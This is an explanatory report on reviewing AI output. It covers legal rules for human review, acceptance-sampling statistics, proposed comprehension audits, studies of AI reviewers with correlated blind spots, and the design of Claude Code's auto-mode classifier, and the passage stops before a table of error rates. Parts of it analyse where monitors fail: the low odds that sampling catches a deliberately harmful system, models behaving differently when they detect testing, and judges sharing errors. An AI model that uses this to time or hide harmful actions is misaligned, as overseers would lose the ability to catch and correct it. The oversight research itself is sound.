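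TikTok's software makes most of the decisions to remove posts, so this is automated review in the strict sense, but it replaced people who checked users' videos, not people who checked another AI system. The 85% figure covers only posts that TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how many harmful posts the software left up, which is what moderators in London would have been looking for. If TikTok wrongly removes a post, its author can complain, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on such complaints. Users can report harmful posts that were left up, but only if they know about them.

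### How much of this AI caused

| Case | Source of the volume | What happened to review |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers' email, 1998 | Email | Sampling and word searches replaced full review |
| Discovery, 2012 | Email | Software ranked the documents, and people read a small share |
| Cigna | Ordinary insurance claims | Doctors signed without opening files |
| Court filings | No clear increase | Lawyers signed without checking citations |
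| TikTok | Users' posts | Software took down most of the content that TikTok removed, and the company planned to cut staff |
| Brokers' advertising, proposed in 2026 | Social media, and AI in prospect | Firms would choose what to approve in advance |

AI output appears as a source of volume only in the last row, and even there FINRA refers only to its potential to add volume. The evidence that AI output has outgrown reviewers is therefore much stronger in software than elsewhere, perhaps partly because no other field keeps records as good as GitHub's. The older cases do support the next step in the forecast, that organizations and their regulators cut coverage when volume outgrows readers. In brokerage and discovery, they also asked for safeguards in return, such as records, training or tests of what went unread. Cigna's system illustrates the risk of cutting coverage without such safeguards.

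The cases don't settle whether thinner review catches fewer faults. Software-assisted discovery probably caught more than reading everything. Nobody measured the change in brokerage.

### What the law counts as review

Several laws require a person to be involved in decisions that software could make alone, but only some of them require that person to read anything.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorized by law and explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, one click by an employee does not stop a decision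 from being "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Batch signatures like those at Cigna would not meet this standard.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a woman a low credit score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A process can therefore involve an automated decision even when a person has the final say, if that person mostly follows the machine. The court did not say how to tell when a lender relies too heavily on a score. A bank clerk who agrees with the score 97% of the time may be relying on it heavily, or the score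 may usually be right.

An applicant cannot tell a careful refusal from a reflexive one, because the letter is the same in both cases. Applicants can ask a company to explain the logic of an automated decision. They can also complain to a data protection authority, which can demand internal records, but in practice someone has to become suspicious before either happens.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for most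 stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to review every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. Otherwise, an organization could probably comply by sampling outputs, if its overseers understood the system and could step in. Approving an output without reading it would not by itself break the rule, but it would be good evidence that oversight was ineffective. National authorities would enforce the article mostly by examining documents and logs, so they could detect a pattern such as 300,000 approvals at 1.2 seconds each if the system recorded the times.

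California's rule on health insurance is the most specific. Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make that decision, and the law lists what they must consider:

- the recommendation of the clinician who requested the care
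- the patient's medical history, as applicable
- the patient's individual circumstances

A doctor who signs without opening the file plainly breaks this rule. The law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who skims the file for ten seconds is harder to fault. State regulators can inspect an insurer's software, and patients can appeal, although the Cigna case suggests that few do. The law does not cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law keeps states from regulating those plans as insurance.

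Lawyers' signatures are held to different standards on briefs and in discovery. For a brief, Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task, and warns that submitting it without appropriate checking could breach the duty of competence. In discovery, Rule 26(g) also requires a reasonable inquiry, but Peck rejected the plaintiffs' argument that MSL's lawyers had to certify their search as complete. He wrote that no lawyer using any method could honestly do so with three million emails.

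A lawyer may therefore sign for millions of emails that nobody read, but not for a brief whose citations nobody checked. This makes sense given how much more work it would take to check the emails. But mistakes are also less likely to be caught in the emails, which get less human review. An opponent can look up a false citation in minutes, whereas nobody outside MSL could have known what the software had rejected if MSL had not agreed to show the plaintiffs a sample of it.

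## What sampling and spot checks can catch

Factories judged their goods by random samples long before lawyers sampled the emails their software had rejected. The factories' methods show what an office can learn by reading some of its AI output, and what it cannot prevent that way.

### Sampling in factories

Harold Dodge worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the US telephone company, from 1917 to 1958, according to ASQ's *Harold F. Dodge*. He and his colleague Harry Romig wanted to know how much inspection was worth paying for when a factory makes parts by the thousand. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, gave an answer for goods that arrive in batches. The buyer first decides what share of faulty pieces would make a batch unacceptable, and how large a chance of accepting such a batch is tolerable. The inspector then follows three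 steps:

1. Inspect a random sample from the batch.
2. If the number of faulty pieces is within a set limit, accept the batch.
3. If it is over the limit, inspect every remaining piece.

In one example, each batch has 1,000 pieces, of which 1% are normally faulty. The buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 5% faulty. The inspector checks 130 pieces and accepts the batch if no more than 3 are faulty. Batches that fail are inspected in full, which brings the average to 164 pieces checked per batch, about a sixth of the total.

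A smaller sample can lead to more inspection overall. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared several plans for a stricter limit of 3%, with 0.45% of pieces normally faulty. An inspector who checks 75 pieces and allows no faults will fail 29% of ordinary batches, and so will inspect an average of 340 pieces per batch. Checking 170 pieces and allowing two faults reduces that average to 205.

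Bell began using these methods in the 1920s. They spread during the Second World War, when the US military applied them to bullets, which can be tested only by firing them, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in a handbook from the US standards agency NIST. Bell staff helped write the wartime sampling plans. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces those plans through to a later military standard.

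### What the method assumes

Spot checks work only if the reviewer can tell a faulty output from a sound one. A gauge can measure a machined part, but whether a letter refusing a claim is fair is a matter of judgment, and two competent readers may disagree. An office can reduce this problem by writing down what counts as a serious fault and having two people separately judge some of the same outputs.

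The theory also assumes that the pieces in a batch come from the same stable process. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman define this as each item having the same chance of being faulty, independent of the others. AI output often violates this assumption because faults come in groups and models change.

Reviewers also need time to reject the batch. Telephone parts can sit in a warehouse until the inspector finishes, and an office could hold each day's letters overnight, but many of an agent's commands take effect immediately.

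Dodge and Romig's calculations also assume that inspectors never overlook a fault, but people reading AI output do. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may not suit characteristics that are vital to how the product works, if checking every piece is feasible. In their first example, an ordinary batch contains 10 faulty pieces, and most of them reach the buyer. That is acceptable for a part that the next worker on the assembly line will notice doesn't fit, but much less so for a wrongly refused benefit.

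### Sampling a continuous stream

AI output often arrives as a stream rather than in batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes another plan by Dodge, for goods on a conveyor belt. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, then checks only a fraction. On finding a faulty item, the inspector goes back to checking everything.

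Suppose an office with 10,000 AI outputs a day adopts this plan, requires 100 sound outputs in a row, and then samples 2%. If reviewers miss nothing, the long-run workload is:

| Fault rate | Share of outputs read | Reads per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.3% | 326 |
| 2% | 13% | 1,334 |
| 5% | 78% | 7,751 |

The plan protects the public well because reading increases when the AI gets worse. But it only works if the office can do thousands of extra reads at short notice. An office that has kept only enough reviewers for 200 reads a day would have to stop the AI or let the output go unread. Derman and colleagues showed that modified versions of the plan can limit the average share of faulty items that get through even when the process is unstable, but offices would still need enough reviewers for the extra checks.

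### The chance of finding a fault

Let *p* be the share of outputs that contain a fault, and suppose reviewers read *n* outputs chosen at random. Each one is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance that the sample contains at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Reviewers don't notice every fault in front of them. If their catch rate is *s*, the chance that an output is faulty and the reviewer notices is *p* × *s*, which takes the place of *p*:

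chance of catching at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ

Suppose the office reads 200 of its 10,000 daily outputs at random.

| Fault rate | Faulty outputs per day | Chance of a catch on the first day, if reviewers miss nothing | Chance if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 63% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2% | 1.2% |

Sampling catches a common fault almost at once, even with mediocre reviewers. But if reviewers sample 2% of the output, a serious fault that happens once a day takes an average of 50 days to appear in the sample, after 49 instances have gone out unreviewed. If reviewers catch only 60% of the faults they read, the average wait rises to about 83 days. Even if they catch every fault they read, there is about a 5% chance that the wait exceeds 148 days.

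The formula treats the sample as a small part of a very large supply, which is accurate enough for 200 out of 10,000. The chance that the sample includes one particular output is the share of outputs that people read. To have a 95% chance of reading the day's one dangerous output, the office would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000.

### What a clean sample allows

If all 200 outputs in the sample are sound, the fault rate may be zero, but a low rate could easily produce the same result. We can take the highest plausible fault rate to be the value *p* that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 1.5%. For a sample of *n* outputs, where *n* is more than about 30, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

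So 200 clean reads are still consistent with a fault rate of up to 1.5%, or 150 faulty outputs a day. Lowering that limit to one faulty output a day would take 30,000 clean reads, or 150 days of sampling with no change to the AI.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The limit can be far higher than the true rate, so the office should report 150 faulty outputs a day as a number it cannot yet rule out, not as an estimate.

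*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, recommends asking two questions when a trial reports no harm: how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question matters as much for AI output. If reviewers catch only 60% of faults, 200 clean reads count as only 120, and the upper limit on the fault rate rises to 2.5%, or 250 faulty outputs a day. An office can't calculate this limit without knowing its reviewers' catch rate, which it can measure by slipping outputs with known faults into the sample.

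### Measuring quality and stopping harm

Sampling is very good at measuring quality. If reviewers check 200 outputs in a day and find 4 faulty ones, the best estimate of the fault rate is 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 5%. If they find faults at the same rate for 20 days, they will have found 80 in 4,000 outputs, and the range narrows to about 1.6% to 2.5%. If reviewers miss faults, the estimate will be too low, and the office can correct it by dividing by the share of faults they catch.

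The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many outputs people read, not on how many the AI produces. A sample of 200 measures the fault rate about as well when the AI produces 100,000 outputs a day as when it produces 10,000. Review capacity is therefore much less of a constraint on an office that only wants to know how often its AI makes mistakes.

Stopping harmful outputs, by contrast, depends on coverage. With 2% coverage and a 60% catch rate, the office stops 1.2% of its faulty outputs. At a 2% fault rate, it catches an average of 2.4 faulty outputs a day and misses almost 198. If output rises tenfold and the reviewers still read 200 a day, they still catch 2.4 but miss almost 2,000. A manager who tracks only the number of faults found would think nothing had changed. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they see, while the errors they miss grow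 with volume.

Dodge and Romig explain that the number of faults in a sample is used to decide whether to act, for example by inspecting the rest of the batch, and not to estimate the batch's quality. NIST makes the same point. An inspector using this method can stop a bad batch but not the few bad pieces in an acceptable one.

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, used sampling and full review for different purposes. Its researchers collected reports of software problems and filtered out those that seemed irrelevant. Two people then separately read 600 of the excluded records and found 4 that belonged in the study, or 0.67%. Among the 780 records that passed the filter, reviewers examined every proposed removal and reversed 28 of 544, or about 5%. The sample was enough to show that few of the excluded records belonged in the study, but finding all 28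 mistaken removals required checking every one. Outsiders can't repeat the sample check because the researchers did not release the list of sampled records or the reviewers' individual decisions.

### When faults cluster or the model changes

Suppose an office's agent produces 10,000 outputs a day in 200 sessions of 50. In 2% of sessions, the agent misunderstands the task and gets all 50 outputs wrong. If reviewers draw 200 outputs at random from the whole day, they have a 98% chance of seeing a bad one. If they instead read four complete sessions chosen at random, they still read 200 outputs but have only an 8% chance of seeing a bad one. Reading whole sessions gives reviewers context that makes each output easier to judge, but an office that does this should count its sample as four sessions, not 200 outputs.

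Faults can also cluster in one subject, such as letters to one group of customers. When quality may vary within a batch, Dodge and Romig recommend drawing random samples from each part in proportion to that part's size. An office could do the same for each type of letter or each team that uses the AI. It could also sample more heavily from small groups, because a proportional sample may include only one or two of their outputs.

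Dodge and Romig expected a factory's quality to hold steady most of the time and then get worse, gradually or suddenly, when a person or machine failed. An AI model update is a similar event, except that it can change all the output at once. Clean samples from the old model are weak evidence of the new one's quality, so the office has to start its count again.

Large changes are easy to spot. If an update raises the fault rate from 0.5% to 5%, the 200 daily reads will contain about 10 faults instead of one. If the rate only doubles to 1%, they will contain about two, and it takes about ten days to be reasonably sure the increase isn't chance. By then, the new model will have produced about 500 more faulty outputs than the old one would have. Averaging results over a month would hide the change for longer. A sensible response, borrowed from Dodge's continuous plan, is to read much more after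 each update until a long run of outputs has no faults.

### Choosing what to read by risk

An office can find more faults by reading the outputs most likely to contain them. It might give each output a risk score based on the type of task, the amount of money involved or the AI's stated confidence. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 daily outputs are faulty and that the score flags 1,000 outputs, including 120 of the faulty ones. The table compares three ways to use 200 reads. It also shows what happens if the AI starts making a new kind of mistake that the score doesn't detect, so that only 10 faulty outputs are in the flagged group.

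| What people read | Faulty outputs read per day if the score works | If the score stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random from all outputs | 4 | 4 |
| 200 from the flagged group | 24 | 2 |
| 150 from the flagged group, 50 at random from the rest | 18 | 3 |

Reading only flagged outputs finds six times as many faults as random reading, as long as the score used to flag them works. If the score stops working, the number of faults found falls from 24 to 2, and the office may well conclude that the AI has improved. Raymond James made a related mistake when it failed to check whether its word list caught misconduct.

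Splitting the reads finds about a quarter fewer faults, but it lets the office notice if the score doesn't work. Over 20 days, the 1,000 reads from the unflagged group would contain about 9 faults if the score works and about 21 if it doesn't. The office can also estimate its overall fault rate by weighting each output it reads by the number of outputs it represents. Each of the 150 reads from the flagged group stands for about 7 outputs, and each of the 50 from the rest stands for 180. This is still sampling, because every output has a known chance of selection. If the office reads only the flagged group, it is making spot checks and learns nothing about the other 9,000 outputs. AI systems that decide what people read may also miss the same faults as the AI that made the output.

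### Faults that nobody looks for

Random selection can give a reviewer unexpected outputs to read, but the reviewer still has to recognize the fault. The local counsel in the *Lexos* case read a brief with an invented citation and did not notice it. If reviewers always miss a certain type of fault, *s* is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of catching it no matter how many outputs they read.

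Reviewers who choose which outputs to spot-check tend to pick ones that look odd, so they rarely pick a fluent letter that relies on a rule that doesn't exist. They may find many faults this way, but only of types they already know about.

Reading fewer outputs more thoroughly can help. Suppose that 2% of outputs rely on a nonexistent source, and that reviewers who spend three minutes on each of 200 outputs a day never notice. If they instead spend the same ten hours on 20 outputs, look up every source and catch 90% of these faults, they have a 30% chance of finding one on the first day and a 97% chance within ten days. Complaints, appeals and reversed decisions are also worth collecting, because they can reveal faults the reviewers weren't checking for.

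### Whether an audit deters a tool

Inspecting some of the work can improve the rest. In Dodge and Romig's method, a factory whose quality slips has to pay for more inspection, which gives it a reason to fix the problem. By 1941 they had reported that this happened in practice. People also take more care when they expect to answer for a decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation.

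An AI tool faces no penalty for failing an inspection, and the prospect of one does not change its next letter unless a person acts on what the inspectors find. A manager can rewrite the tool's instructions, its developer can retrain it on its mistakes, or a customer can switch to another supplier. So audits can deter the people who build and run a tool, if they face some of the consequences of its faults. A small chance of discovery can deter a clerk who would lose a job over it, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a tool.

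AI systems might also behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. Random selection avoids this problem if reviewers choose outputs only after the system has produced them, because nothing in the task can reveal which ones they will read. But if a system tried to do harm, this office would have only a 1.2% chance of catching any single harmful act.

### Auditing what people understand

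AI research laboratories could also sample their staff's understanding of the AI's work. This is the aim of the "comprehension audits" that Bodkin and colleagues propose. The unit they examine is a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution can include hundreds of code changes, so a few audits can cover a lot of output. The audit works as follows:

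1. External auditors with expertise in the field spend months inside the laboratory, learning its systems and following its work.
2. They choose a contribution and study its code, results and records without telling the people responsible.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that the team can't cram.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they ask the team what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
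5. They grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Someone on the team must be able to answer on every important aspect, but no one has to know everything.

After a failure, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

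The researchers use the formula for at least one hit to work out how many randomly chosen contributions auditors must examine to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They describe 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. But a laboratory where 25% of contributions would fail is already in serious trouble, and 17 passes in a row would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 16%. The table also assumes that auditors always recognize a failure. If they recognize only 60%, a 99% chance of catching at least one failure takes 29 audits at a 25% failure rate and 152 at 5%.

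The researchers estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff 150 hours, not counting the auditors' initial training. At that rate, 90 audits would take the auditors about 4,100 hours.

Auditors could choose contributions that are important or that show warning signs, such as few human comments on the code or little time spent inspecting the AI's work. The researchers think such signs become important when failures are rare, but they caution that good numbers don't prove good understanding. They also want auditors to choose some contributions at random and report those results separately. Auditors may drop a contribution after studying it if they see evidence that the team understands it, but not if they chose it at random, because they could then skip the cases that would make the random results informative.

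One objection is that nobody fully understands modern AI models. The researchers therefore expect staff to explain how they designed and built a model, what process they followed and what they found, but not why the model behaves as it does. Another objection is that staff will become scapegoats for work they couldn't control. The proposal bars retaliation and makes managers responsible for fixing failures.

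Objections about auditors' independence are harder to answer. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access have a reason to go easy on it, and a laboratory racing its rivals has a reason to weaken the audits. The researchers suggest that governments should eventually require the audits and stop laboratories from choosing their own auditors. Until then, the audits would face the same competitive pressure as code review.

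Unsound work can also pass. Under the proposed grading, an error of scientific judgment does not count as a failure of understanding. A team could explain its design perfectly and still miss a dangerous line in one of several hundred AI-written changes.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a laboratory, and the paper's two worked examples are fictional. The proposed pilot would last about three months and would not restrict any releases. It would test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, and whether they can prepare within the time allowed. The researchers admit that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the audit had missed gaps in their understanding. It might help to include in the meetings some competent researchers who had no part in the work, without telling the auditors who they are, and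 check whether the auditors fail them.

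## AI systems that review AI output

Random sampling shows how often an AI system makes mistakes, but it leaves most of the output unread. A second AI system can read all of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers eventually reviewed more pull requests than people did. How far an AI reviewer can replace a human one depends on its role and on which faults it misses.

### Four roles for an AI reviewer

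| Role | What the AI system does | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Describes the output | Judging the output and finding whatever the description omits |
| Commenting | Points out possible faults | Reading the output and deciding which comments are right |
| Choosing | Flags or ranks outputs so that a person reads only some | Judging the outputs it selects |
| Approving | Lets outputs through | Only the cases it refers to someone |

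AI review in the form of comments leaves the human reviewer the most to do, but the comments can also narrow what the reviewer looks at. Newman and colleagues found that 57% of developers who dealt with AI comments used them to understand a change or guide their attention. A reviewer who looks closely where the AI commented and skims elsewhere will tend to miss whatever the AI missed.

People also change the role they give a tool. In the same survey, 46% of those who used AI for review had it draft comments and chose which to post, while 23% let it post comments automatically. One interviewee let a review agent post comments by itself, then went back to sifting them first because colleagues found them too wordy.

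### An example with 100 faults

Suppose an office's AI produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of which contain a serious fault, and human reviewers catch 60% of the faults in the outputs they read. If they read every output, they catch 60 faults and miss 40.

The office then adds an AI reviewer that also catches 60%, and holds back an output if either reviewer finds a fault. If their misses are independent, the AI catches 60% of the 40 faults that the person missed, and only 16 get through. If the AI misses exactly the same faults as the person, 40 still get through and the second review was wasted. Most real pairs fall in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then:

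share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.4, a correlation of 0.42 means that 26 faults get through.

The office could instead use AI to choose what the person reads. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, including 80 of the 100 faulty ones. The person reads those 1,000 and catches 60% of the 80, which is 48.

| Arrangement | Faults caught | Outputs a person reads |
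|---|---|---|
| Person reads everything | 60 | 10,000 |
| Person and AI both read everything, independent misses | 84 | 10,000 |
| Person and AI both read everything, same misses | 60 | 10,000 |
| AI filter, then a person | 48 | 1,000 |
| AI alone | 60 | 0 |

The filter catches fewer faults than full human review because the AI must flag a fault and the person must then recognize it. When both read everything, either can catch it. But the filter saves 90% of the reading, and the person could spend some of that time reading the flagged outputs more closely. If that raised the catch rate on those outputs from 60% to 75%, the office would catch 60 faults, as many as before.

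The share of faulty outputs the reviewer catches might not rise, because 920 of the 1,000 flagged outputs are sound, and a person who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next flag too. The office could instead hold back everything the filter flags, which would stop the 80 faulty outputs in that group but also block the 920 sound ones. A reviewer releases the sound outputs, but also releases 32 of the faulty ones.

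The figure of 48 is based on the assumption that people are no better at recognizing the faults the AI flags than the others. If the AI mostly flags faults that people also find easy, the person could catch as many as 60. Shared blind spots therefore do less harm when the AI is used as a filter than when it is used for a second opinion.

### What AI reviewers catch

A catch rate of 60% is generous for the AI reviewers in one controlled test. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then reviewed them under ten arrangements. A single review caught between 20% and 40% of the planted errors on average. Results varied widely by type of error:

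| Type of planted error | Caught by Claude Opus 4.6 | Caught by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48% | 58% |
| Inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Missing handling of context | 13% | 26% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 21% |

Both models were much better at spotting something wrong in the output than at noticing that something was missing. GPT-5.4 also had the original request, which should have made missing functionality easier to find, but it caught only about a fifth of those omissions.

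Only 21% to 35% of the reviewers' findings matched a planted error. The reviewers from outside Anthropic raised about four unmatched findings per review. Some of these may have been real faults already in the work, because the scoring counted every unplanted fault as a false alarm. Others came from gaps in a reviewer's knowledge, such as when it reported a real tool as nonexistent. The reviewers' severity ratings were little help in telling correct findings from unmatched ones, since the outside models rated 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their unmatched ones as major or critical.

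The test has several weaknesses. Song worked alone, matched findings to errors by software without checking the matches by hand, and used material in Korean, so the software may have scored reviews in English too low. Developers have since released stronger models. Results on code alone were somewhat better but still far from reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the planted errors in code, and 47% of its findings matched a planted error.

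As part of its move to automated review of every code change, Anthropic tested its reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. It found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. All of those bugs had already passed the checks in place at the time, so the result is more impressive than it sounds. In the office example, catching a third of the 40 faults that the person missed would leave about 27. But the finding doesn't account for false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. An engineer would also have had to notice the right comment among many others and act on it.

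Developers who work with AI reviewers also report mixed results. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate at least that often. Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their review, and only 4% said it had lowered it. These answers are compatible, since a second reader who misses a lot can still find things that the first one missed.

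### When a reviewer breaks good work

An AI reviewer that can rewrite an output may also damage it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming problems and then had each review the solutions. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run code, and it returned either the draft or a revised version. The researchers checked the result with hidden tests.

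| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review did more harm than good partly because Claude's drafts contained only 10 failures to fix and 106 correct solutions to break, so even a small tendency to make unnecessary changes outweighed the fixes. For reviewers of this kind, the imbalance will grow as AI systems write better code. In practice, tests would catch many of the broken solutions, and a reviewer that only comments breaks nothing unless someone follows bad advice. But one developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described AI comments that looked sensible but were wrong, which led developers to change their code and introduce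 problems.

Adding a reviewer was also an expensive way to improve the weaker model's work. Codex with Claude as reviewer solved 89.7% of the problems at $0.44 per problem, while Claude working alone solved 91.4% at $0.23 per problem.

### Whether different models miss the same faults

One remedy for shared blind spots is to have one company's model review the output of another's. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and researchers have found that their mistakes overlap a good deal.

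Simple agreement is a poor measure of it, because accurate models agree often by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. One standard measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

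They also tested nine models as judges of other models' answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model had actually done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%.

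*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) points to a reason AI judges miss errors. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake itself. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

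Both studies used mainly multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but more recent work on models as judges has similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when picking the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family, so using models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate on that test, and the most independent panel did not always give the most accurate majority vote.

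Larger panels of AI reviewers therefore add less than their numbers suggest. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Six leading models with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about 1.9 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

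Some of this overlap arises because hard questions are hard for everyone. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, but any sensible forecaster would have been wrong about a surprising event. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the baseline that researchers choose. This is a good reason to doubt claims about why models err together, but it matters less to an office that wants to know how many faults will get through, since a fault that both reviewers miss gets through whatever the reason.

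Song's experiment comes closest to ordinary review, and a second model did help there. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 shared 52% of their findings on average, while a Claude review and one by an outside model shared 37% to 46%. In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the 150 errors, while two by Claude caught 64. Independent reviewers with the same individual catch rates would have caught about 96. The mixed pair's gain over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was small enough to be due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using a different model and how much from using a better one.

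What a reviewer sees can also make it more independent. Of the ten arrangements, the lowest-scoring had Claude review its own work a second time in the same conversation. Access to sources may help more than another opinion. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of AI judges that overlook the same altered facts, and checks their riskiest approvals against source material. For example, several models may all find an invented court case plausible, but looking it up would show that it doesn't exist.

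### Why AI review may not lighten the load

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had as much trouble keeping up with the volume as those who didn't. This may be because overloaded developers adopted the tools, but the four roles suggest another reason. When an AI system summarizes or comments, the person still has the whole output to read, and the comments add to it. Among developers who dealt with AI comments, 89% checked whether they were valid, and 28% of respondents said that AI feedback was hard or slow to verify at least half the time. AI saves a lot of time only when it chooses or approves, because people then stop reading some of the output. Few of the developers surveyed used AI to prioritize between pull requests.

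### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode goes further by replacing a person's approval of each action with an automated check. When Anthropic explained how it built auto mode, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 they were accepting 97%. Anthropic also reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

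Auto mode does not review everything. It lets Claude read files, search them and edit those in the project folder without a check, since the user can inspect and undo such edits later. A separate AI model, the classifier, judges the remaining actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot sway it. The classifier works in two steps:

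1. A quick check gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking.
2. If the quick check objects, the model reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

When the AI reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

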